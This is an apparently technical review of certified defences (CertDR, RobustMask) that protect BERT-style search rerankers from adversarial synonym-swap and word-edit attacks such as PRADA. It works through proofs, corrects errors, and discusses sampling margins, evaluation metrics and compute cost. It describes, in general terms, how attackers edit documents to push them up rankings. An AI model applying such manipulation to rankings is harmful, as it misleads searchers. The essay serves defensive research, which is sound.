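In the example, this is 0.9 if "economical" is the synonym with the least in common. Let $E$ be the number of words that the attacker may replace, and let $o_{(1)},\dots,o_{(E)}$ be the $E$ smallest overlaps in the document. If every word has a perturbation set of the same size as those of its synonyms, then for every permitted $d'$

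$$\bar f(q,d')\le \min\bigl(\bar f(q,d)+o_d,\ 1\bigr),\qquad o_d=1-\prod_{j=1}^{E}o_{(j)}.$$

The notation is awkward because a high $o_w$ is good for the defender and a high $o_d$ is bad. The value $o_w$ measures how much two words' perturbation sets overlap, while $o_d$ measures how much of a document's set of copies an attacker can replace with new ones.

Wu and colleagues prove the theorem with Lagrange multipliers and two lemmas from SAFER, but there is a shorter proof. Let $C(d)$ be the set of all possible copies of $d$. The original and attacked documents have the same number of copies, $N$. Split the attacked document's copies into those it shares with the original and those that are new:

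$$\bar f(q,d')=\frac1N\sum_{R\in C(d)\cap C(d')}f(q,R)\;+\;\frac1N\sum_{R\in C(d')\setminus C(d)}f(q,R).$$

The first part is at most $\bar f(q,d)$, because it adds up only some of the scores in that average and no score is negative. Each score in the second part is at most 1, so that part is at most the share of copies that are new.

A copy belongs to both sets only if its word at every position is in the perturbation sets of both the original word and the attacker's replacement. The share of copies in common is the product of the overlaps at all positions, and the overlap is 1 where the attacker changes nothing. To make this product as small as possible, the attacker would pick the synonym with the least overlap for each word and use the budget on the words with the smallest overlaps. This minimum is the product in the theorem, so at most $o_d$ of the copies are new.

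### Why the limit cannot be lower without more information

Wu and colleagues also prove that the limit is tight. If the defender knows only a document's smoothed score and its overlaps, some reranker with the same smoothed score would exceed any smaller limit. That reranker gives a score of 1 to every new copy the attack creates and places as much of the original document's total score as possible on the copies that survive the attack. In the example, the nine surviving copies share the total of 4, the lost copy scores 0 and the new one scores 1, which gives a smoothed score of exactly 0.50.

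The proof printed in the 2022 paper needs a repair. It has two cases, depending on whether the smoothed score is larger than the share of copies in common. If it isn't, the printed reranker gives a 1 to every copy of the attacked document, including all the shared ones, so the original's smoothed score is $1-o_d$ instead of the required value. In the other case, the proof requires a subset larger than the set it comes from. The theorem is still correct, because the reranker described above works in both cases. SAFER uses a similar construction for classifiers.

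Even though the bound is tight, a real attack may raise a score by less than $o_d$. The worst-case reranker gives some synonyms the maximum score and others zero, while the scores of a reranker that has learned to treat synonyms alike would barely change. In Cohen and colleagues' terms, the certificate is conservative, so a list that fails the test may still be robust.

### How much overlap a document needs

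The overlaps are multiplied together, so small differences between perturbation sets compound quickly in a long text. The table assumes that every replaceable word has the same overlap.

| Words the attacker may replace | Overlap of each | Limit on the rise in score, $o_d$ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 0.99 | 0.18 |
| 58 | 0.99 | 0.44 |
| 1,129 | 0.99 | 0.99999 |
| Any number | 1 | 0 |

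The rows for 58 and 1,129 words correspond to the average lengths of an MS MARCO passage and document. With an overlap of 0.99, two perturbation sets of 100 words differ in a single word. Even so, an attacker who may edit every word of a passage could in theory raise its score by up to 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1. For a document, the limit is about 1, which is useless because no score can rise by more than that.

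With sets of 100 words, 0.99 is also the highest overlap below 1. Ten words with that overlap give an $o_d$ of 0.096, and an eleventh takes it above 0.1. To keep the limit under 0.1, a document of any length can therefore have at most ten replaceable words with an overlap below 1.

Ye and colleagues make this possible by grouping words into clusters. They call two words synonyms if their vectors are similar enough, using adjusted word vectors like PRADA's. A cluster contains a word, its synonyms, their synonyms, and so on. Each word's perturbation set is its whole cluster if the cluster has fewer than 100 words, and otherwise the 100 members closest to it.

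In a small cluster, every word therefore has the same perturbation set as its synonyms, so the overlap is exactly 1. Only words in large clusters add to $o_d$. The construction also meets the theorem's condition that synonyms have perturbation sets of equal size, since two synonyms always belong to the same cluster.

Wu and colleagues describe $T_w$ as the nearest neighbours of $w$ within its synonym set. This description alone doesn't guarantee that these sets overlap fully or have equal sizes. If "fine" has the synonyms "good" and "thin", which are not synonyms of each other, the set for "fine" has three words and the set for "good" has two. But Wu and colleagues also cite SAFER's synonym network as the usual form of the dictionary, so they presumably used clusters too.

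Clusters lower the quality of the random copies because meaning can drift along a chain of synonyms. For example, "good" may end up in the same cluster as "thin" by way of "fine", and some copies of a document about a good restaurant would then call the restaurant thin. Ye and colleagues measured this effect on film reviews by varying the maximum size of the perturbation sets for a small text classifier.

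| Maximum perturbation set size | Accuracy on unaltered reviews | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.47% | 65.58% |
| 50 | 88.48% | 77.32% |
| 100 | 88.09% | 81.16% |
| 250 | 84.83% | 79.98% |
| 1,000 | 67.54% | 65.13% |

Larger sets overlap more, so the gap between the two columns narrows from 23 points to about 2. But beyond 100 words, the copies become so garbled that both figures fall. With BERT as the classifier and sets of at most 100 words, certified accuracy was 87.35%. CertDR does much worse for ranking, certifying at most 15.5% of BERT's lists in any of Wu and colleagues' tests.

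When the overlap is 1 throughout, a document and any edited version of it have the same set of copies, so their smoothed scores are identical. This property, called perturbation invariance, holds here by construction. PIAT's training is designed to approximate it.

A search engine could get the same guarantee with far less computation by replacing every word with one fixed member of its cluster before scoring. *Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Attack with Differential Privacy* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2021) mentions two earlier defences for classifiers that map words or sentences to a smaller set of standard forms. In large clusters, averaging can use the nearest 100 words instead of merging them all. It may also keep more of the original wording's meaning. Wu and colleagues don't compare the two approaches, so it is unclear whether averaging ranks documents better.

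Wang and colleagues also criticise SAFER for slowing down classification by comparing synonym sets. The slowdown seems avoidable because a word's overlap depends only on the dictionary, so a search company could calculate it once per word and then look it up.

### From one document to the whole list

Let $d_K$ and $d_{K+1}$ be the documents at ranks $K$ and $K+1$ in the smoothed ranking. An attacked outsider scores at most $\bar f(q,d)+o_d$, and no outsider starts with more than $\bar f(q,d_{K+1})$. The list is therefore certified if

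$$\Delta L_q=\bar f(q,d_K)-\bar f(q,d_{K+1})-\max_{d\text{ below rank }K}o_d>0.$$

Ye and colleagues' condition for classifiers is stricter, since the lead has to exceed twice the limit. A single edit to a text can both lower the score of the right label and raise the score of a wrong one. In search, an edit to one page doesn't change the scores of the other pages, so the defender subtracts the limit only once.

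CertDR's criterion combines the highest score among documents outside the top $K$ with the largest $o_d$ among them, even if these belong to different documents. Suppose the document at rank $K$ scores 0.80, the next one scores 0.50 with an $o_d$ of 0.10, and a long document near the bottom scores 0.05 with an $o_d$ of 0.45. Then $\Delta L_q = 0.80-0.50-0.45=-0.15$, so CertDR does not certify the list. Yet neither of the two lower documents can reach the top $K$, because their highest possible scores are 0.60 and 0.50.

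Checking each document separately avoids this. The condition becomes

$$\bar f(q,d_K)>\bar f(q,d)+o_d\quad\text{for every } d\text{ below rank }K.$$

This version certifies every list that the original criterion does, and sometimes more. It needs almost no extra computation, because the search engine already has to estimate all the smoothed scores to find the documents at ranks $K$ and $K+1$. The improvement should be greatest on lists whose documents differ widely in length or in the number of words they contain from large clusters.

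The scale from 0 to 1 makes some lists hard to certify even with full overlap. A sigmoid converts raw scores of 6 and 5 to 0.9975 and 0.9933, a gap of only about 0.004. Both documents look clearly relevant, and the gap is small even though their order may be stable. Certificates are easiest to get where a list passes from clearly relevant documents to clearly irrelevant ones, and few lists do so exactly between ranks 10 and 11.

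### Estimating the scores from samples

Nobody can calculate a smoothed score exactly, because a passage with 100 choices for each of 58 words would have $10^{116}$ copies. Wu and colleagues instead average the scores of 1,000 random copies of each document, so a list of 100 documents needs 100,000 passes through the reranker.

An average of 1,000 scores differs a little from the true average, and Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a large error. For $n$ independent scores between 0 and 1, the chance that their average is too high by more than $t$ is at most $e^{-2nt^2}$, and the same limit applies to an average that is too low. With $n=1{,}000$ and $t=0.043$, the limit is about 2.5%. A certificate could be wrong if the estimate for $d_K$ is too high or the estimate for $d_{K+1}$ is too low. The chance that either error exceeds 0.043 is at most 5%, and if neither does, the estimated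 gap is too large by at most 0.086. The estimated $\Delta L_q$ therefore has to exceed 0.086, rather than 0, for a certificate at 95% confidence.

The figure of 0.086 allows for errors in only two scores, which would be enough if the defender had chosen the two documents beforehand. But the estimates themselves determine which documents seem to be at ranks $K$ and $K+1$. The true runner-up may be another document whose estimate happens to be low. A safer test limits the error for all 100 documents at once. By Ye and colleagues' formula, the required margin is then

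$$2\sqrt{\frac{\ln 20+\ln 100}{2\times 1{,}000}}\approx 0.123.$$

Suppose the documents at ranks 10 and 11 have estimated scores of 0.62 and 0.48, and the largest $o_d$ is 0.04, so the estimated $\Delta L_q$ is 0.10. This passes if the margin is 0.086 but fails if it is 0.123. The document-by-document check also needs the larger margin.

More copies would reduce the margin, but halving it takes four times as many. With the 5,000 copies per text that Ye and colleagues used, the margin would fall from 0.123 to 0.055. A different statistical test might help more. Hoeffding's inequality holds even when scores are spread as widely as possible, with many near 0 and many near 1. If a document's copies mostly score about the same, the average of 1,000 is far more accurate than the inequality guarantees, and a test that used the measured spread could accept smaller gaps.

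Sampling error also limits how many certificates one list can have. The gaps between neighbouring documents cannot add up to more than 1, so at most 11 of them can exceed 0.086. With 1,000 samples, certification on a list of 100 documents must therefore fail for at least 88 of the 99 possible values of $K$, even if the overlap is full and no attack could succeed.

The 95% confidence applies to each list separately. If none of 200 test lists were robust, up to ten could still receive a certificate on average, though the real number is probably much lower because Hoeffding's inequality is conservative. The certificate also applies to the exact smoothed scores, while a live search engine ranks by estimates. If an attacked document's true score is just below that of $d_K$, sampling error could still rank it higher. Ruling this out would require an additional margin between the scores.

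### Training on noised documents

The theorem holds for any reranker, but one trained only on normal text will rank randomly altered copies of documents badly. Replacing every word at once does far more damage than an attack that swaps a few. Without special training, smoothing roughly halved BERT's MRR@10 on MS MARCO documents.

Wu and colleagues therefore train the reranker on the kind of text it will have to score. They replace every word of each training document with a random member of its perturbation set and minimise

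$$\max\bigl(0,\ 1-f(q,d^{+}_{\text{noised}})+f(q,d^{-}_{\text{noised}})\bigr),$$

where $d^+$ is a relevant document and $d^-$ an irrelevant one. This is the usual ranking loss applied to noised text, and like random synonym augmentation it needs no attacker.

If the loss uses the same 0-to-1 scores as the certificate, it reaches zero only when the relevant document scores 1 and the irrelevant one scores 0. Training then widens the gap between relevant and irrelevant documents, which helps certification, but it does little to separate irrelevant documents from each other. Because MS MARCO typically labels only one relevant document per query, this kind of training should favour certificates for small values of $K$.

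### What the proof assumes

The theorem fails unless synonyms have perturbation sets of equal size. Suppose the set for "cheap" contains only "cheap", while the set for "economical" contains "cheap" and nine other words. All of the first set lies within the second, so the overlap is 1 and $o_d$ is 0, which by the formula means the attack cannot change the score. But nine tenths of the attacked document's copies are new, and its score could rise by as much as 0.9. SAFER's clusters prevent this, but a company that edited its synonym dictionary by hand could easily break the condition without noticing.

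Synonymy also has to be symmetric, so that if "economical" may replace "cheap", then "cheap" may replace "economical". Clusters rely on this, because otherwise a word could belong to another's cluster but not the other way round. Wang and colleagues make a stronger assumption, that all the words in a synonym set have identical synonym sets. Ordinary language often violates this. For example, "fine" is a synonym of both "good" and "thin", but "good" and "thin" are not synonyms of each other. SAFER's weaker assumption is enough for the theorem.

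A less obvious assumption is that the list was clean to begin with. If a writer has already moved a page into the top ten with synonyms, the search engine sees the edited page there, and the certificate only guarantees that no lower document can push it out. Symmetry allows a second check for this case. Ye and colleagues prove that a smoothed score cannot fall by more than the limit either, and the original page is always within reach of the edited one by reversing the swaps. So if

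$$\bar f(q,d)-o_d>\bar f(q,d_{K+1})\quad\text{for every } d\text{ in the top }K,$$

then no page owes its place in the top $K$ to permitted swaps. Wu and colleagues do not include this check, though it uses only numbers that CertDR already calculates. With full overlap it passes whenever the original criterion does, since the swaps have no effect on the score.

CertDR further assumes that nobody tampers with the query. This is reasonable for ordinary search, where the query comes from the person searching.

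The defender's random swaps do not have to resemble the attacker's. In *Text-CRS*, Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023) object that SAFER treats all the words in a perturbation set as equally likely, although some are much closer in meaning than others, and they propose drawing close synonyms more often. SAFER's certificates are still valid with uniform sampling, because the proof covers every permitted swap however the attacker picks it. But uniform sampling makes the copies less like the original text, so favoring close synonyms could improve the smoothed ranking and widen the gaps between scores. The overlap formula would then need a new proof, since it counts every copy equally.

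The most criticized assumption is that the defender knows the attacker's synonym dictionary. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, call this unrealistic, noting that some attacks allow up to 50 synonyms for a word and others use BERT to suggest replacements that suit the sentence. Their method and *RobustMask* both hide random words instead of swapping them, so neither needs a dictionary.

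The defender's list only has to contain the attacker's, not match it, because a proof that covers extra swaps still holds. A search company could combine several public synonym lists and cover any attacker who draws on one of them. But each added list links more words together, so clusters grow past 100 words and fewer words keep an overlap of 1. Raising the maximum size of the perturbation sets would restore the overlap, but in SAFER's experiment a maximum of 1,000 lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews by 21 points. Replacements that a language model generates for each sentence are even harder to cover, because almost any word can fit in some sentence.

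## What the synonym certificate covers and what it costs

CertDR's certificate guarantees that no permitted synonym swap can promote a document into the top results, but only for the ranked lists that receive it. Wu and colleagues counted these lists on 200 queries from each version of MS MARCO, with 100 candidates per query. They allowed the attacker to replace every word, and to be certified, a list had to clear the 0.086 margin for sampling error.

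### How many lists receive a certificate

The certified robust query rate is the percentage of queries whose list receives a certificate for a given $K$, with each query counting for 0.5 percentage points. The table gives this rate for BM25, BERT and Duet, a 2017 neural ranker that combines exact word matches with learned word meanings.

| $K$ | BERT, documents | BERT, passages | BM25, documents | BM25, passages | Duet, documents | Duet, passages |
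|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.5 | 14.0 | 3.0 | 12.5 | 9.5 | 7.0 |
| 2 | 12.5 | 15.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 14.5 | 1.5 | 8.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 10.0 | 7.5 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 13.0 | 15.0 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 9.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 0 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |

With BERT, CertDR protects the first place on 31 of the 200 document lists and 28 of the passage lists. For a first page of ten results, the numbers fall to 6 and 19. At $K=40$ and above, CertDR certifies no BERT lists.

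The decline must come from the score gap between ranks $K$ and $K+1$, which shrinks on most lists as $K$ rises. CertDR subtracts the largest $o_d$, the most that swaps could add to a document's score, among all documents below rank $K$. Raising $K$ only removes documents from that group, so the amount subtracted can't grow. The shrinking gap is consistent with the noised training, which mainly separates the one labelled document from the rest.

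The rate does not fall steadily, because each $K$ tests a different gap. Suppose the top six documents score 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.60, 0.58 and 0.20, and the largest $o_d$ is 0.05. The gaps after the third and fifth documents are wide enough to certify the list at $K=3$ and $K=5$, but the gap after the fourth is too narrow to certify it at $K=4$. On the passages, BERT has 15 certified lists at $K=4$ and 30 at $K=5$. Wu and colleagues explain that an attack can often move the fifth document into the top four even when no lower document can reach the top five. Nothing obvious makes rank 4 special, so some of the dip may be chance.

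BERT has the highest rate on both collections for every $K$ up to 10. Wu and colleagues suggest that its training on a large body of text helps it handle synonyms. The comparison between models may also depend on how one rescales their scores to between 0 and 1. BM25 scores are often above 10, and a sigmoid turns any such score into more than 0.9999, which leaves almost no gap to certify.

BM25's rate on documents stays at 0.5% from $K=30$ to $K=90$. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that word statistics are more robust than learned embeddings, but 0.5% is a single query, and its certificate could be one of the false ones that a 95% confidence level allows. The same caution applies to BERT's six certified document lists at $K=10$.

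These rates are far below the 87.35% certified accuracy that Ye and colleagues reported for BERT on film reviews. Wu and colleagues give two reasons why ranking is harder. The more convincing one is that the certificate depends on a whole list. CertDR needs a wide gap in scores at a particular place in a list of 100, whereas a film-review classifier needs one between only two labels, which are usually far apart. Their other reason, interactions between documents, is less convincing because a BERT cross-encoder scores each document by itself.

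A weaker attacker would be easier to rule out. PRADA changes about 45 words in a document of average length, and a certificate limited to 45 swaps would have a smaller $o_d$. The published rates don't show how many more lists would pass, because they don't separate lists that fail because of a large $o_d$ from those that fail because of a small gap.

The certificate also covers only the 100 candidates the retriever supplied. Synonym swaps could bring another page into this shortlist, since some swaps raise a page's BM25 score. CertDR has not estimated that page's smoothed score, so the certificate places no limit on where the page might rank.

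### The loss on clean documents

The search engine has to rank every list by smoothed scores, whether or not the list receives a certificate, and this lowers ranking quality on every query. Three papers report the loss for BERT rerankers, and the table gives all their MRR@10 figures on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Study | Test queries | Original ranker | Smoothed, ordinary training | Smoothed, noised training | Loss with noised training |
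|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 200, documents | 0.4428 | 0.2259 | 0.3635 | 18% |
| Liu and colleagues | 1,000, passages | 0.3831 | – | 0.3202 | 16% |
| *RobustMask* | 6,980, passages | 0.343 | 0.195 | 0.319 | 7% |
| *RobustMask* | TREC DL 2019 | 0.857 | 0.667 | 0.774 | 10% |

Noised training recovers much of the ranking quality lost to smoothing, but never all of it. Without noised training, smoothing removes nearly all the benefit of reranking. For example, in *RobustMask*, the smoothed BERT scored 0.195 on the passages, while BM25 alone scored 0.187.

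The absolute scores are not comparable across studies because their setups differ. Wu and colleagues reranked 100 long documents that a word-matching retriever returned for each query, while Liu and colleagues reranked BM25's top 100 passages. *RobustMask* used BM25's top 1,000 passages and a BERT model trained to judge which of two passages is more relevant.

That model also started below the same paper's ordinary BERT reranker, which scored 0.352. *RobustMask* attributes this partly to overfitting. Noised training may reduce overfitting, which would make smoothing look less harmful than it is. Against the ordinary reranker, the loss on passages would be 9% instead of 7%, still well below the other two studies' figures.

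One likely cause of the loss is that random copies rarely keep the query's words. If a word's perturbation set has 50 members, the word remains in only one copy in 50. A page about cheap flights is then scored mostly on copies that replace "cheap" with "inexpensive", "economical" or a less similar word. Words without synonyms, such as most names, remain in every copy. The loss is smaller when classifying film reviews because many different words express the same opinion. Ye and colleagues' BERT classifier was right on 91% of reviews before smoothing and on at least 87.35% afterwards.

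Liu and colleagues also measured ranking quality under attack, with nine manipulated passages in every list. They included two other neural rankers: ConvKNRM, which matches short phrases, and PROP, a BERT-style model with extra pretraining for search.

| Ranker | Original, clean | Original, attacked | CertDR, clean | CertDR, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvKNRM | 0.2461 | 0.1692 | 0.1816 | 0.1592 |
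| BERT | 0.3831 | 0.3225 | 0.3202 | 0.3026 |
| PROP | 0.3902 | 0.3352 | 0.3351 | 0.3199 |

CertDR makes the rankings steadier. The attack lowers BERT's MRR@10 by 0.0176 with CertDR, compared with 0.0606 without it. But CertDR scores so much lower on clean lists that it still ranks worse under attack than the undefended model. With BERT and PROP, even its clean score is slightly below the undefended model's score under attack. ConvKNRM with CertDR scores below plain BM25, which reached 0.1874 on the same clean lists. By MRR@10, CertDR makes search worse no matter how many queries are attacked.

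The small difference between clean and attacked scores probably comes mainly from smoothing itself, because averaging over synonyms reduces the effect of a swap whether or not the list is certified. Liu and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the certified top $K$, but certificates can explain only a small part of it, since at most 15% of Wu and colleagues' BERT passage lists received a certificate for any single $K$.

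### The conditional success rate

Wu and colleagues also tested CertDR against PRADA and compared it with an undefended BERT and with random synonym augmentation, which adds two altered versions of each document to the training data.

| Collection | No defence | Augmentation | CertDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents ($K=10$) | 96.7% | 57.0% | 40.0% |
| Passages ($K=5$) | 91.4% | 64.6% | 57.4% |

They conclude that CertDR defends best, but the last column is not an ordinary attack success rate. It is a conditional success rate, which counts only the lists that received a certificate before the attack. If $Q_c$ is the set of queries with such lists, $n_q$ the number of documents attacked on a list and $r_q$ the number that rise, the rate is

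$$\frac{1}{|Q_c|}\sum_{q\in Q_c}\frac{r_q}{n_q}.$$

For documents at $K=10$, 3.0% of the 200 lists are certified, or about six. With nine attacked documents per list, as in the original PRADA test, the 40.0% figure is based on roughly 50 documents and the 96.7% figure on 1,800. Even if those 50 documents were independent, chance could shift the 40.0% figure by more than ten points either way.

The published 40.0% success rate for PRADA against CertDR leaves out the other 194 lists. The overall rate could therefore be anywhere from 1.2%, if PRADA raised no documents on those lists, to 98.2%, if it raised every one. For the passages, where about 30 lists count, the range is 8.6% to 93.6%.

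Selecting lists this way can also make a defence look stronger than it is. A certified list has a wide gap between ranks $K$ and $K+1$, and its documents might be harder to move under any ranker. A method that certified only one list and kept every document on it in place would have a conditional success rate of 0%, however badly it did on other lists.

A 40.0% success rate on certified lists is consistent with the proof, because the rate counts any rise in rank, while the certificate only rules out entry into the top $K$. An attack that moves a document from rank 60 to rank 35 counts as a success, but it leaves the top ten unchanged.

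Conditional accuracy is better suited to text classifiers, for which Wang and colleagues introduced it. There, the certificate guarantees that the label cannot change, and the metric measures how often the label of the attacked text is correct. They note that conditional accuracy is, as expected, higher than ordinary accuracy because it counts only certified inputs. They also plot it against the share of inputs certified to show how much of the test set each result covers. Wu and colleagues report the certified rates separately but leave them out of their comparison with the other defences.

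Later papers have repeated the comparison. Liu and colleagues list a conditional rate of 56.9% for CertDR in the same column as the other defences' ordinary rates, with a note in the caption. The introduction to *RobustMask* gives the 57.4% as PRADA's success rate against CertDR without mentioning that it is conditional.

For a fair comparison, one would attack the same documents under every ranker and report, across all lists, how many documents reach the top ten and how much MRR@10 falls. To compare the rankers on certified lists alone, one would also attack the undefended and augmented rankers on those same lists, so that any difference would come from the defence and not from the choice of queries.

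Liu and colleagues provide part of this comparison, because their MRR figures cover all 1,000 lists. Under attack, augmentation scored 0.3315 and CertDR 0.3026. Their location square deviation score, which measures how far documents moved between the clean and attacked lists, was 32.3 for the undefended BERT, 18.9 with augmentation and 16.3 with CertDR. CertDR kept the order slightly steadier than augmentation, but ranked worse both with and without an attack.

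### Scoring a thousand copies of each candidate

For a list of 100 candidates, CertDR's 100,000 passes through the network compare with 100 for an undefended cross-encoder.

*Recall What Is Missing* (2026) reports that BGE-base, a cross-encoder roughly the size of BERT, scored 200 candidates in about 110 milliseconds on one RTX 4090, a high-end consumer graphics card. At that speed, reranking 100 candidates takes about 0.055 seconds normally and about 55 seconds with CertDR. A search engine that handles 1,000 queries per second would need 55 of these cards for normal reranking and 55,000 with CertDR. Long web documents would take even more time.

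A smaller model is faster, but still too slow. SBERT's documentation page *MS MARCO Cross-Encoders* lists a two-layer model that scores 9,000 passages per second, which would need about 11 seconds per query.

Comparing synonym sets can add time. Wang and colleagues timed SAFER at 230 seconds per film review and 97 seconds per news article. A search company could avoid this delay by comparing the sets in advance. It could also generate the copies when it indexes a page, so that only the scoring has to happen after the query arrives.

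Using fewer copies saves time but weakens the certificate. With 50 per candidate, a query would take just under 3 seconds, but the margin for sampling error would grow from 0.086 to about 0.38, and very few lists have a gap that wide where it is needed. Smoothing only the top 20 results of an ordinary reranker would also save time, but an attacker could get a page into those 20 by fooling the ordinary reranker. The proof would then fail because the engine would not have calculated the original page's smoothed score.

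Computing the rankings in advance is more realistic. CertDR would take about 150 hours on one card for 10,000 popular queries, and the engine could store the results until the candidates changed. This would remove the delay for those queries, but searchers would still get the less accurate smoothed ranking. Most of the stored lists would also have no certificate for the top ten.

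## Smoothing by masking words instead of swapping them (RobustMask)

CertDR's proof covers only swaps from a synonym dictionary that the defender knows. *RobustMask*, a method from December 2025, avoids the dictionary by hiding words instead of replacing them. It makes many copies of a document, hides some of the words in each at random, scores every copy and ranks the document by the average score. An attacker's edits can affect only the copies where at least one edited word is still visible. The number of these copies depends on how many words the attacker changes, regardless of the replacements, so the same calculation covers synonyms, unrelated words and misspellings.

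RobustMask replaces each hidden word with a mask symbol. BERT was originally trained largely to predict the words behind such symbols, so it should handle a masked passage better than one full of random swaps. Like CertDR, RobustMask also gives the reranker extra training on altered text, in this case masked passages.

The idea comes from image classification. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, made many copies of an image, each with all but a few random pixels hidden, then classified the copies and took a majority vote. With 45 of 784 pixels visible, the method classified about 97% of handwritten digits correctly. For the median image, they proved that no change to eight pixels would alter the answer. Zeng and colleagues adapted the method to text classification as RanMASK, and RobustMask extends it to ranking.

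### How often an edited word stays visible

Take a document of $T$ words, of which the attacker edits $R$ and each copy shows $k$. There are $\binom{T}{k}$ ways to choose the visible words, all equally likely. A copy is unaffected if all $k$ visible words come from the $T-R$ that the attacker left alone, which can happen in $\binom{T-R}{k}$ ways. The share of copies that show at least one edited word is therefore

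$$\Delta = 1-\frac{\binom{T-R}{k}}{\binom{T}{k}}.$$

For a single edit, this is $k/T$, the share of words left visible. The table lists $\Delta$ for a 58-word passage, the average length in MS MARCO.

| Words hidden | Words visible | 1 edit | 5 edits | 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 41 | 0.71 | 0.999 | 1 |
| 60% | 23 | 0.40 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 6 | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.93 |

When 30% of the words are hidden, a single edit is still visible in most copies. With twenty edits, every copy shows at least one, because only 17 words are hidden. $\Delta$ is useful only when masking is heavy and edits are few. Masking 90% of the words can partly contain PRADA's four or five swaps in an average passage. But PRADA makes about 45 swaps in an average web document, and at the same masking rate about 99% of copies would still show at least one of them.

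### An extra factor in the printed theorem

The limit on an attack follows in a few lines. Let $N=\binom{T}{k}$ be the number of possible copies, and let $g(x)$ be the smoothed score of document $x$. The original and edited documents have identical copies wherever the edits are hidden, so those scores cancel:

$$g(x')-g(x)=\frac1N\sum_{\text{affected copies}}\bigl[s(x'_H)-s(x_H)\bigr]\ \le\ \frac1N\sum_{\text{affected copies}}s(x'_H).$$

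Here $s(x_H)$ is the score of the copy that shows only the words in set $H$, and scores lie between 0 and 1. There are $\Delta N$ affected copies. If $\beta$ is their average score after the edit, the last sum is $\Delta N\beta$, and dividing by $N$ gives

$$g(x')-g(x)\le \beta\,\Delta.$$

RobustMask's Theorem 1 has a different right-hand side, $\alpha\,\beta\,\Delta$, where $\alpha = 1/N$ is the probability of drawing any one copy. The proof replaces the sum over affected copies with their total probability, $\Delta$, but then also multiplies by $\alpha$, which counts the same probability twice.

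The printed version is false for the four-word text "cheap flights to Rome". Hiding two words at a time gives six copies, and "cheap" is visible in three of them. Suppose all six copies score 0, and the attacker replaces "cheap" with a word that makes those three score 1. The average rises from 0 to 0.5. The corrected limit is $1\times0.5=0.5$, which equals the actual rise, while the printed limit is only $\tfrac16\times1\times0.5$, or about 0.08.

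The extra factor is tiny for longer texts. For 58 words with 30% hidden, $\alpha$ is about $5\times10^{-15}$. Under the printed theorem, an attacker who rewrote the whole passage could then raise its score by at most that amount, so any measurable gap between the documents at ranks $K$ and $K+1$ would be enough for a certificate.

### Why β cannot come from the unaltered document

Removing $\alpha$ repairs the theorem but not the certificate, because the defender also needs a value for $\beta$. Levine and Feizi's theorem uses $\Delta$ alone, which amounts to setting $\beta$ to 1. Zeng and colleagues introduced $\beta$ to get a tighter limit. In a classifier, an edit can take votes from the right label, but no more than the affected copies gave that label before the edit. RanMASK's $\beta$ therefore depends on the original text, which the defender has.

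In ranking, the danger is that an attacker raises a low-ranked document's score. The possible gain depends on the words the attacker will write, so $\beta$ describes a text the defender has never seen. To estimate $\beta$, RobustMask treats randomly chosen positions as the attacker's edits, keeps the masked copies in which at least one of these positions is visible, and averages their scores. It never puts new words in those positions, so the estimate describes the unaltered document.

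That estimate is also just the document's ordinary smoothed score. Any set of $k$ visible words is as likely as any other to overlap with randomly chosen positions, so averaging over positions gives every masked copy equal weight. Both papers compared the two quantities, found them almost identical, and took this as support for using one in place of the other. But the arithmetic makes them agree for any model, so their agreement is not evidence of what an attacker could achieve.

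The substitution makes the limit smallest for the lowest-scoring documents, which have the most room to rise. Suppose the documents at ranks 10 and 11 have smoothed scores of 0.10 and 0.04. With $\beta$ estimated as 0.04, the limit $\beta\Delta$ cannot exceed 0.04, so the gap of 0.06 passes the test for any number of edits. The list would count as safe even though an attacker could replace every word of the lower document with the text of a better result.

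A valid version subtracts the old scores instead, so the rise is at most $\Delta$ times the difference between 1 and the affected copies' average score before the edit. For a document with a score near 0 this is almost $\Delta$, so setting $\beta$ to 1 loosens the bound only slightly. *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) studies a related guarantee for classifiers, that a label stays among the $k$ most likely ones when an attacker changes a limited number of features. It proves that its limit for hiding features at random is almost tight, and leaves to future work whether information about the classifier can give larger guarantees.

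RanMASK has a milder form of the same problem. Its $\beta$ concerns the right text, but the estimate averages over random positions, while an attacker picks the words that matter most. Suppose 75% of the copies of a news article are labelled "sport", and one edited word is visible in 30% of the copies. The estimated loss is $0.75\times0.30$, or 22.5 points, which leaves a majority of 52.5%. But if every copy that showed the word "goalkeeper" was labelled "sport", changing that word could lower the share by the full 30 points, to 45%. The certificate would then be wrong, whereas the article would not have been certified under the stricter test with $\beta=1$.

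### The claimed certified rate of 58%

RobustMask reports a certified robust query rate of 58% at $K=10$, against 9.5% for CertDR. It also reports certifying more than 20% of top-10 candidates against edits to up to 30% of their content. The paper is dated 29 December 2025. There seems to be no corrected version or public code, so it is uncertain which formula produced these figures.

In the results, fewer queries receive a certificate as the masking rate rises, but the certificates cover more edits. With the factor $\alpha$, nearly every list would pass for any number of edits at any masking rate, so the experiments may well have used $\beta\Delta$ without $\alpha$, though the estimate of $\beta$ would still undermine them.

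Another gap in the printed procedure is that it compares the document at rank $K$ only with the one at rank $K+1$, as if no lower document could gain more. But $\Delta$ depends on length when the budget is a share of the words. With 90% masking and a budget of 10%, $\Delta$ is 0.28 for a passage of 30 words and 0.74 for one of 120. A long passage at rank 40 might therefore overtake the document at rank 10 when a short one at rank 11 cannot. Checking each lower document separately, as suggested above for CertDR, would fix this.

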